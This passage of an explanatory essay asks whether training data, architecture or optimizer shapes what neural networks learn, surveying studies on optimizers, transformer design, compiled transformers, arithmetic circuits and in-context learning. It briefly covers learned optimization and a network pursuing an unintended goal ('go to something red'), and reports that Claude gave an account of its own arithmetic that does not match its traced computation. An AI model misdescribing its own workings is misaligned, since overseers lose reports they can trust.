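The model's output for a new example is 3τ when the label is 1 and τ when it is −1. Both are positive, so the model assigns the label 1 to every new example and gets almost half of them wrong. A model trained with gradient descent gives the first feature more weight relative to the constant ones, and it classifies every new example correctly unless negative examples outnumber positive ones by three to one or more.

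### Optimizers in larger networks

Researchers can prove exact results for linear models, but they have to rely on experiments for networks with several layers. Wilson and colleagues compared optimizers on four tasks: image classification, predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, and two ways of parsing sentences. On all four, simple gradient descent on random batches, with or without momentum (which carries part of each step over to the next), did better on new data than the Adam family. It did so even where the Adam family had reached the same or a lower training loss.

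Gradient descent does not always do better than adaptive methods. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports simulations in which Adam and similar methods beat gradient descent more often than not. In either case, networks trained on the same data with different optimizers can reach a similar training loss but behave differently on new inputs.

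Besides accuracy, the choice of optimizer can affect how much a network forgets. Pascanu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared Adam with Shampoo, an optimizer that also takes into account how changing one weight affects the slopes for others. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, two classes at a time, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and never returning to earlier pairs. At the end, the network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair. The one trained with Shampoo had also forgotten a good deal but still recognized some of the earlier digits. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

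In a related test, the networks learned three versions of the digits one after another, each with the pixels scrambled differently. The researchers gave every optimizer the same starting weights and averaged the results over ten runs. The networks trained with Shampoo again forgot least, and their internal vectors varied in fewer independent directions, which may explain why later training disturbed them less. The networks had only one or two hidden layers, and Pascanu and colleagues present the results as illustrations for an argument. How much the effect matters in a large language model remains an open question.

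Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) ran a test on a much larger set of new data in *Same Error, Different Function*. They trained networks to predict how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day. They combined four architectures with three optimizers: gradient descent on random batches, Adam, and Muon, a newer method that treats a layer's weights as one matrix. They compared the 12 combinations on 564,795 observations not used in training and found no statistically detectable difference in average error for 59 of the 66 possible pairs.

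To separate the optimizer's effect from chance, Cortesi and colleagues trained each architecture with every optimizer from the same starting weights and the same order of examples. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models trained with two different optimizers made predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of a single optimizer. In the exception, switching the transformer between Adam and Muon made no more difference than running the same optimizer again. Across the comparisons, predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while average errors differed by less than 0.7% of the typical error.

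These two numbers are compatible. Suppose two forecasts each miss the best possible forecast by 5% of the typical error, in opposite directions. They are 10% apart, but the squared error of each is only 0.05² = 0.25% above the minimum. The gap can still matter in practice. When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to select stocks, the amount of trading differed by up to 58% between portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns.

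Such differences are easier to find in stock price prediction, because prices are so noisy that many forecasts are about equally good. A simple linear model had a lower average error than any of the networks. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the penalty on large weights separately for each optimizer, so the comparison is between complete optimizer setups rather than the update rules alone.

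Some settings do only affect how fast training proceeds, as Betker claimed of all of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, compared training runs at moments when they had reached the same loss. Most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared in this comparison. They also varied a setting p in the update

change in a weight = −η × m / (v + ε)^p

where m is a running average of the weight's recent slopes, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With p = 0 the optimizer resembles ordinary gradient descent, and with p = ½ it is close to Adam. Changing p continued to affect how the updates were distributed among the weights even when the loss was the same.

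### Networks that learn to copy, and networks that don't

A clear demonstration of architectural bias uses a single training image. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to output whatever image they received as input, using only a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten 7. Every architecture in the study could represent perfect copying, and every network learned to reproduce the 7. But one example fits "copy the input", "always draw this 7" and countless other rules equally well. To see which rule the networks had learned, the researchers tested them on other digits, pictures of clothing and abstract patterns.

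| Architecture | Output on new images |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, one layer | mostly random noise |
| Fully connected, many layers | the training image |
| Convolutional, up to about five layers | a fairly accurate copy of the input |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | something like the outlines of the input |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | the training image |

The noise has an exact explanation. One can split any new image x into a multiple of the training image and a remainder that has nothing in common with it. A one-layer network without activation functions, trained by gradient descent, outputs

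f(x) = (the part of x along the training image) + R × (the remainder)

where R consists of the random starting weights. Training never changes how the network treats the remainder, for the same reason that gradient descent in the two-weight example only moves along (2, 1).

Convolutional networks copy well because their design applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so a rule that copies one pixel correctly will copy them all. A single image also contains hundreds of patches, and each acts as a separate example. When the patches were large enough to cover the whole image, the networks again tended to output the training image.

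Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also trained stacks of layers without activation functions. Such a stack can represent the same functions as a single layer, provided that no layer is too narrow, so adding depth changes only the path that gradient descent takes through the weights. The deep stacks tended to output the same 7 whatever the input, while the single layer produced noise.

More data helped some architectures and not others. Trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, a 20-layer convolutional network learned to copy its input, which it had failed to do when trained on one image. Fully connected networks with one and ten layers also reproduced new digits well, but they still failed on other kinds of images. Anyone who tested the three networks only on digits would have concluded that they had learned the same thing.

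### Small changes that affect long inputs

Copying a single image is an artificial task, and fully connected networks are poorly suited to it. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows that differences can also appear between good architectures. The team trained 26 transformers with 7 to 8 billion weights, called OlmPool. All the models trained on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, followed by 10 billion tokens of long documents to prepare them for long inputs. The learning rate and the division of text into tokens were also the same.

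The researchers varied four features, each of which at least one well-known model family uses:

- extra normalization, which rescales the query and key vectors before the network computes attention scores and makes training more stable
- grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share their key and value matrices to save memory
- sliding windows, which limit three out of every four layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens
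- initial training on stretches of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192

They then tested the models on HELMET, a set of tasks with long inputs, such as answering questions about documents. With inputs of about 32,000 tokens, the best model scored 56.4 and the worst 29.9, which is 47% lower. Most of the features did little harm individually. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. The number of these features in a model predicted its score better than any other single measure, accounting for about two-thirds of the variation.

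This may be because all four restrict attention in some way. The more tokens there are, the higher a relevant token's score must be relative to the others for it to receive the same share of attention. If 32,000 other tokens have equal scores, a token needs a score about 10.4 higher than theirs (the natural logarithm of 32,000) to receive half of the attention. Bertsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with normalized queries and keys spread their attention more evenly, which would make it harder for one token to receive that much.

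The usual measurements predicted the long-input scores poorly. Differences in training loss accounted for only 29% of the variation in those scores, and a set of 16 standard short tests accounted for 17%. Even the 8,000-token version of HELMET, taken before the training on long documents, accounted for only 32%. The loss comparisons between Llama and Mamba in the previous section may therefore have missed similar differences. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw no visible effect from changing the length of text that a model processes, but they compared losses and scores on short tasks, where the OlmPool models also looked very similar.

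OlmPool is strong evidence against the idea that data alone determines behavior, because its architectures are all transformers of nearly the same size and all trained successfully. Developers had found that Llama 3 adapts to long documents more easily than Olmo 3, but could not tell whether the architecture or Llama's undisclosed training data was responsible. In OlmPool, the Llama 3 architecture was still among the best when trained on the same data as the others, so Bertsch and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to its design.

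### Bias against social groups

The same disagreement has arisen publicly over systems that treat groups of people differently. In June 2020 PULSE, a program that sharpens pixelated portraits, turned one of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Many sharp faces shrink to the same pixelated picture, so the program has to choose among them. It searches the faces that an existing image-generating network can produce.

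Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased. He said that an image-generating network made everyone look white because it had trained mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Critics took him to mean that data is the only source of bias. LeCun replied that he had been talking only about this system.

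Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued against the general claim in an essay titled *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). Her main example was compression. Engineers often prune a network to run it on a phone, setting a large share of its weights to zero. Hooker and her colleagues had pruned networks that classify celebrity photographs by hair color. The training photographs stayed the same and overall accuracy barely changed, but errors rose disproportionately for groups that were rare in the data, such as blond men.

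If a group makes up 1% of the data and its error rate rises from 10% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, so an engineer could easily miss the change. Hooker also pointed out that training length and methods that protect the privacy of people in the data can affect rare examples more than common ones.

The optimizer may have a similar effect. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the setting p for a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, the loss on most images fell, but the highest losses could rise. The set of images with the highest loss also changed. The experiment did not involve social groups, but it supports Hooker's general point that changing the learning algorithm can move errors from some examples to others.

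LeCun's and Hooker's claims are compatible, because he described what happens when the data changes and the algorithm stays the same, and she described the reverse. Both causes are necessary in the hair-color example. Blond men would not be rare in a balanced dataset, and their error rate would have been lower without pruning. Hooker argues that engineers should not treat the data as the only thing they can change. Balancing a dataset requires knowing who belongs to which group, and developers often lack that information.

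### What more data would change

People who credit the data respond to these experiments by arguing that the learning algorithm fills gaps in the data, so its influence should shrink as the data grows and covers more kinds of input. This is correct in the two-weight example. If the data also included the input (1, 0) with the output 2, only the weights (2, 1) would fit both examples, and all three runs would end there.

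Variety matters more than quantity, however. A thousand more examples such as (4, 2) with the output 10 would leave the three runs exactly as far apart as before. The 60,000 digits also lack variety. Their corners are nearly always black, so they contain almost no information about how to copy a corner pixel. An image has 784 pixels, so 784 images would be enough to make the one-layer network copy everything, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

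On LeCun's account, better coverage would also fix PULSE. It would probably remove most of the forgetting that Pascanu and colleagues observed too, because a network that trains on all ten digits together has no earlier task to forget. For the stock forecasts, better coverage would work only in principle. Each input has a single best forecast, and models that come close enough to it must agree with one another, but prices are so noisy that getting that close could take far more data than the market's single history provides.

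AdaGrad fails on the problem that Wilson and colleagues constructed, however large the training set is, because every new example brings features that occur nowhere else. The problem is artificial, but they note that real datasets often have the same structure, with a few common features that are useful and many rare ones that only seem useful.

The answer also fails for OlmPool, at least over the range that Bertsch and colleagues tested. They trained two of the architectures on up to 2 trillion tokens, more than 14 times the original amount, and the gap between them stayed about the same from 140 billion tokens onward. They also extended the training on long documents from 10 to 50 billion tokens, and the worst architecture still scored lower than the Llama architecture had after 1 billion. Far more data might close the gap, but the results showed no sign of it.

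Whether more training data would reduce the harm from pruning depends on which photographs engineers add. Adding more in the same proportions would leave blond men as rare as before, but adding more photographs of blond men would probably help.

For some tasks, no dataset can rule out every wrong method. Pascanu and colleagues give the example of adding two numbers. Every training set has a longest number, so a network can fit all the examples with a method that works only up to that length. They conclude that more data will not fundamentally solve the problem and that the learning algorithm has to favor general procedures. They don't show that a different optimizer would achieve this, and they concede that it is hard to say which biases engineers should build in and which properties a network should learn from data.

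## The case that training builds a new algorithm inside the network

The architecture fixes the operations in a network's forward pass, but not the algorithm the network learns. People who hold the third view accept that a transformer performs the same sequence of operations whatever data it was trained on, but they don't think this explains how it solves its task.

A computer's processor repeats the same cycle whether the computer is playing chess or sorting a list of names. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next one. A chess program and a sorting program are still different algorithms, even though it is accurate to say that the processor only ever runs one algorithm and that everything else is data in its memory. In a neural network, the forward pass corresponds to the cycle and the weights to the program in memory.

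The comparison is imperfect. A processor can repeat a step as often as a program requires, while a transformer sends each input through a fixed number of layers. Also, people write most computer programs, whereas a language model's weights come from training.

### Training as compilation

In his 2017 essay "Software 2.0", Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described neural networks as a new way of programming. In ordinary software, a person writes source code and a compiler translates it into machine code. In Software 2.0, engineers supply a dataset and an architecture, which serves as a rough skeleton of the program. The dataset is the source code, and training compiles it into weights. Notes on a later lecture, Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), describe training as a search through a restricted part of the space of all programs that gradient descent can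 search efficiently.

Training is better described as a search than as compilation, because the result of a search depends on where it starts and how it proceeds. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code, so two correct compilers produce programs that behave alike wherever the programming language defines the behavior. Training offers no such guarantee, as the two optimizers in the two-weight example showed. In this respect a dataset is more like a set of test cases, which a program can pass by any method.

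### The search and what it finds

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish the base optimizer, the process that adjusts the weights, from the learned algorithm, the model that process produces. The two can work in completely different ways. Gradient descent searches for good weights, but the image classifier it produces generally doesn't search for anything when it processes a picture. A network could in principle learn to run its own search, for instance by comparing possible plans, and Hubinger and colleagues examine the risks of that case.

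"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that whether a system runs a search depends on its internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. In another of the paper's examples, a network learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward throughout training. Only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would reveal which one the network had learned.

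Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) claim in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training data and still compute their outputs in essentially different ways. Such networks may behave differently on new inputs, so the researchers consider standard tests insufficient to show that a widely used system is safe.

They also use a result from statistics to explain how the data and a preference for simplicity jointly select a solution. It compares a simple solution that fits slightly worse with a complex one that fits better. In Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to all possible weights in light of the data, the comparison is approximately

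log(probability of simple / probability of complex) ≈ c · log n − a · n

where n is the number of training examples, a is the extra loss per example of the simple solution, and c is the difference in complexity. The simple solution is more probable as long as n / log n is below c / a. If a is 0.01 and c is 10, that is the case up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond this point the complex solution is more probable, although the architecture hasn't changed. Networks learn by gradient descent and not by Bayesian inference, so the formula may not apply to them exactly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on transformers in which training did first approach a simpler solution and then move to a more complex one.

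### Writing programs into a transformer

Researchers can show that one architecture holds many algorithms by putting the algorithms there themselves. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language designed for this purpose, in which each operation corresponds to a part of a transformer. Some operations change the value at every position separately, as a transformer's small fully connected networks do. Two others, *select* and *aggregate*, together correspond to an attention head. *Select* determines which positions each position reads from, and *aggregate* averages the values at those positions.

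Weiss and colleagues write of compiling programs to "transformer hardware", but their compiler only worked out how many layers and heads a program needs. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that produces the weights, so the transformer can run the program without training. They compare the stages to ordinary compilation, with the weights corresponding to machine code.

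One of their programs computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

1. Set *is_x* to 1 where the token is x, and to 0 elsewhere.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average *is_x* over the selected positions.

In the compiled transformer, a fully connected layer carries out the first step as a lookup table. An attention head does the rest by giving all selected positions equal scores, and therefore equal attention. The vector at each position has 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold *is_x* and the result.

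With different numbers in the attention head's matrices, each position could put all of its attention weight on the position just before it. The network would then compute whether the previous token was an x. The table shows both programs on the input "xacx".

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *is_x* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal shares: fraction of x so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Whole share on the previous token: was it an x? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

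Both versions have the same layers, connections and operations, but one keeps a running average over the whole text and the other looks back a single step. Calling these one procedure with two settings would be a stretch, though it is a reasonable description of the AND and OR units.

Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs that sort numbers and check whether brackets balance. They concede that such tidy weights may not be realistic, although training could in principle produce them.

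Weiss and colleagues had already tested whether training finds similar programs. Their RASP programs for reversing a sequence, sorting it and checking one type of bracket all need two layers with one attention head each. Transformers of that size, trained separately on the three tasks, reached average accuracies of at least 99.3%. In the network that reversed sequences, the second layer's attention matched the written program, but the first layer computed the sequence's length in a different way. A single layer was enough to reach 99.0% accuracy on sorting. The sorting networks seem to have counted how often each symbol occurred, which works because there were few different symbols.

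The researchers could also influence which method a network learned without changing the task. For three harder tasks, including sorting, they changed the loss to also reward attention patterns like those of their own programs. The networks then learned similar patterns and still solved the tasks with more than 99% accuracy.

### What the architecture rules out

The architecture still matters. According to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), functions with short RASP programs are easy for a transformer to represent, and other functions are harder. Some functions are impossible for a given architecture to represent, whatever its weights.

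The classic example is XOR, a logical function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that all three numbers in a threshold unit are adjustable, so that it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
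| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large, so it must also be above 0. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights can satisfy all four, regardless of the training data.

Adding a second layer lets a network compute XOR. If one unit computes OR and another computes AND, a third unit can output 1 when OR − AND − 0.5 is above 0, which happens only when exactly one input is on.

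Transformers have a similar limit. In the induction task, the network must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example "baebcabebdea". The final token is "a", and "b" followed the previous "a", so the correct output is "b". This kind of problem is common in language modeling, for instance when a name appears for the second time in a text.

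Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a transformer with one layer can solve the task only if

h × m × p ≥ C × n

where h is the number of attention heads, m the length of the vectors, p the number of bits of precision, n the length of the input, and C a positive constant. If the input becomes a thousand times longer, the minimum size grows a thousandfold as well. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay constant, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

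In the proof, Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number that picks out one of them. Alice can send Bob one message, and Bob must then give the value of that bit. Because Alice doesn't know Bob's number, her message needs at least k bits to work in every case.

The transformer's input encodes this problem. Bob puts a token before each of Alice's bits, using "?" for the bit he picked and 0 for the others. The input ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob picks the second, the input is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. A network that solves the induction task outputs the token after the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants.

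In a one-layer transformer, Alice's tokens affect the final output only through a weighted average and a total weight in each head. Alice can send these numbers for all heads in a message whose length is proportional to h × m × p, and Bob can calculate the rest. The message must contain at least k bits, so h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to k.

Two layers avoid this bottleneck. The first layer copies the previous token into each position. The second can then look for a position where the copied token matches the current one and output the token at that position. This circuit is called an induction head. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are enough even if the network has to match the last several tokens instead of one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports that one-layer transformers are also limited in recognizing balanced brackets.

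The number of layers also mattered in the experiments by Weiss and colleagues. A transformer with two layers reversed sequences with 99.9% accuracy. With one layer, accuracy fell to 23.1%, and doubling the number of attention heads in that layer raised it only to 41.2%. An architecture can therefore rule out an algorithm, but the two-layer transformers still learned different procedures for different tasks.

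### Networks that work without trained weights

The best evidence that an architecture can itself contain the solution to a task comes from *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019). Gaier and Ha searched for architectures that work when every connection has the same untrained weight. They started with very small networks and changed them by inserting units, adding connections or switching activation functions. They tested each architecture with six values of the shared weight, between −2 and 2, and favored architectures with high average scores and few connections.

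The tasks included swinging a pole upright on a moving cart and balancing it, walking on two legs, and driving a simulated race car. Gaier and Ha compared the best layouts from the search with standard hand-designed ones. The table gives average scores over 100 trials, where higher is better.

| Task | Layout | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
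|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | Searched | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole | Standard | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking | Searched | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking | Standard | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Driving | Searched | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Driving | Standard | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

The layouts found by search did far better than the standard ones when all connections shared one random weight. Some are also tiny. A network for a walking task in *Exploring Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) has 44 connections, compared with 2,760 in a hand-designed network for the same task.

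The pole network is small enough for a person to follow. The cart's position is 0 at the middle of the track, and the network flips the sign of the position to get the force on the cart. The force therefore pushes the cart right when it is on the left and left when it is on the right. The size of the weight changes how hard the push is but not its direction.

The method also worked to some extent on handwritten digits. A layout found by search classified 82.0% of them correctly on average with a random shared weight and 91.9% with the best shared weight. A linear classifier with thousands of trained weights scores 91.6%, and a small convolutional network with trained weights scores 99.3%.

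These networks prove that a layout can contain an algorithm, but not that ordinary architectures work this way. The search tested layouts on the task itself, so information about the task that would normally enter the weights during training entered the layout instead. A different task also led to a different layout, whereas engineers use nearly the same transformer architecture for novels, chess games and computer code. Gaier and Ha contrast their networks with those that ordinary architecture search produces, of which they write, "The weights *are* the solution".

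Even the searched networks depended on their weights. Performance collapsed when each connection received its own random weight, as the table shows. Gaier and Ha also tried searching with a single weight value, such as 0.7, but the resulting network failed completely when they changed the value to 0.6.

A network's layout and its weights aren't always separable. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), training starts with a standard architecture and random weights, and only chooses which connections to use, without changing any weights. But removing a connection has the same effect as setting its weight to zero, so one can describe the result as either a new layout or new weights.

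### Algorithms or heuristics?

Another objection is that training may give a network only rules of thumb, not an algorithm. Arithmetic is a good test, because schoolchildren learn an exact procedure for it.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four language models, including the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. To find which parts of a model matter for a problem like "226 − 68 =", they replaced one part's output with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the second half of the network, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers.

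Most of these units respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others are active when, for example, the first number is even. Each unit changes the scores only a little, but together they make 158 the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to such patterns, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

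The researchers then switched off the units one type at a time. On problems that fit the pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29% from a starting level of 95%, more than it fell on problems that didn't. Accuracy didn't drop to zero, partly because units of other types still supported the right answer.

The researchers looked for a different method earlier in training by testing copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved as it trained. The heuristics built up gradually. In every copy they tested, starting with the first that was good at arithmetic, switching off 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign of an earlier exact procedure that the heuristics had replaced.

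The finding may not apply to all networks. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic themselves, and they acknowledge that people tend to see familiar concepts in a model. The models they studied also represent a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it difficult to work digit by digit. They say models with one token per digit might give different results.

Small transformers trained only on arithmetic do seem to work with individual digits. Quirke and Barez (2024) found in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* that a one-layer transformer trained to add long numbers processed the digits in parallel streams and used different methods for different positions. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) copied the weights of a six-digit addition model into a larger network, then trained that network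 on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network used the copied circuits for both operations, so the learned procedure had transferred with the weights, much as a program can be copied to another computer.

Researchers also disagree about the large models. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study of GPT-J, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues examined. In that account, GPT-J represents numbers as points on a helix, or spiral, which would give addition a more systematic basis than a collection of separate rules. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of two-digit additions right, so even a systematic method would have to be imprecise. Whether the model implements an algorithm also depends on how one defines "algorithm".

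Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found something between a textbook method and a collection of heuristics. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path uses approximate values to estimate the sum at roughly 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, and together the two paths give 95.

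This works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so only one of them can be less than 5 away from the estimate. The nearest candidates to 92 are 85 and 95, and only 95 is less than 5 away. The method gives the right answer for any two numbers, as long as the estimate is off by less than 5 and the last digit is correct. It is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, although it differs from the one taught in school.

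When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is not the method Anthropic found when it traced the calculation. A model's description of its own calculations is therefore poor evidence of how it performs them. Anthropic cautions that its tracing method also reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

Neither result shows that the architecture fixes the algorithm. The heuristics in Pythia developed during training while the architecture stayed the same. In Llama 3, about 45% of the important units for each arithmetic operation were important for that operation alone, so the model uses partly different units to add and to multiply, even though its weights are the same. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* also describes models as learning their own strategies during training.

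The results do count against a version of the third view in which training produces a clean program like those written in RASP. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also think that learned programs will often behave like collections of partial programs and heuristics rather than clean programs.

A model that subtracts, a model that translates French and a model with random weights can all be described as matching patterns and adding up scores. A defender of the fixed-algorithm view could call this one procedure and say that only the patterns differ, but this shared description can't explain why only one of the models answers 158.

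## Whether changing only the data changes the internal algorithm

Compiled transformers show that one architecture can implement different algorithms, but people wrote those algorithms. To find out whether data alone can produce different algorithms, researchers have to train networks on different data with the same learning algorithm and compare what the networks learned. Most use small artificial tasks, because they can then work out in advance which algorithms would solve the task and which test inputs would distinguish them.

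### True labels and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on the small images of CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. They kept the architecture, the optimizer and all its settings the same. The table gives results without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights.

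| Network | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | true | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet | random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | true | 100% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | random | 100% | 10.5% |

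With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time. A larger network learned 95.2% of the labels for about a million ImageNet photographs, each labeled at random with one of 1,000 classes.

The networks trained on random labels must have stored those labels in some form. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits of information, so the weights must hold roughly 166,000 bits about the labels. With true labels, a network can reach the same training accuracy by recognizing the objects in the images, such as cats and trucks.

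*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that because the same networks can also fit random labels, their design must allow very complicated functions. A theory of learning therefore can't explain why these networks do well on new images by saying that their design only allows simple functions.

The experiment is weaker evidence about internal algorithms, because Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and did not examine how the networks computed their answers. One network can also both memorize and recognize images. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted all the labels and still classified new images better than chance, though their errors rose steadily as the share of random labels grew. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. In some setups the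 first stage helped with the later task, so the networks must have learned something useful about the images as well as the labels. In others it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialized.

### Remembering a label or copying it

Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Nobody designed transformers for this in-context learning, so it could come from the architecture, from the text they train on, or from both. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. The network received eight images, each followed by its label, and had to predict the label of a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training.

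In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call bursty, the character in the ninth image had already appeared three times among the first eight. A network could then either copy the label from earlier in the sequence or remember it from training. A second character also appeared three times, so outputting the most frequent label was not enough.

Two tests distinguished copying from remembering. One used new characters and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so only copying could work. The other used familiar characters, but the ninth image showed a character missing from the first eight, so only remembering could work.

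As the share of bursty sequences in the training data grew, transformers became better at copying and worse at remembering. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Copying emerged only when the data was bursty and contained many rare characters.

At first the transformers could do one or the other but not both. That changed when Chan and colleagues made some characters much more common than others, according to the rule

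frequency of the r-th most common character ∝ 1 / r^α

With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the transformers only copied labels. With α = 1, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters make up about 29% of all occurrences, and the transformers copied the labels of new characters but also memorized those of the most common ones. The 12,800 characters include rotated and mirrored versions that Chan and colleagues added. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same rule, with α close to 1.

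Changing only the data therefore changed which method the transformers used. But the data didn't have this effect on every architecture. Chan and colleagues trained two types of recurrent network on the same sequences. Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time and carry a summary forward. These had as many layers and weights as the transformers, and the researchers tried many training settings, but none of the recurrent networks did better than chance on the copying test.

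### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that the switch from remembering to learning in context can happen at a threshold. In their experiments, a task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. The transformer receives up to 16 examples, each a list x and a number

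y = w · x + noise

and has to predict y from each x and the examples before it. All the training sequences came from M tasks that the researchers had drawn at random beforehand. M is their measure of data diversity.

One way to solve the problem is to store all M tasks, give each a weight according to how well it fits the examples, and average their predictions. No method has a lower training loss. Another is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w from the examples alone and is the best choice for new tasks. If w is a single number, the ridge estimate is

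(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (x₁² + x₂² + … + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in most of the experiments.

Suppose the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, and the examples come from a new task with w = 5. After one example with x = 1 and y = 5, the method with stored tasks estimates w at almost exactly 3, because 3 is the closest stored task. Ridge regression gives 5/1.25 = 4. After four such examples, the stored-task estimate is still 3, while the ridge estimate has risen to 20/4.25, or about 4.7.

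With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's predictions closely matched those of the stored-task method, and the transformer did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training sequences without adding tasks. This brought the transformer closer to the stored-task method when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression when it was above that threshold.

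This result is a problem for the argument that data determines behavior by determining the minimum of the loss. The stored-task method achieves that minimum, but above the threshold the transformer learned a different method, which has a slightly higher training loss and works on tasks that were not in its training data.

The threshold also depends on the learning algorithm. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered it, and extra layers or longer vectors raised it. For a smaller transformer, with four layers instead of eight and vectors half as long, the threshold was about 2,900 tasks. A dataset with 10,000 tasks is therefore above the threshold for the small network and below it for the large one.

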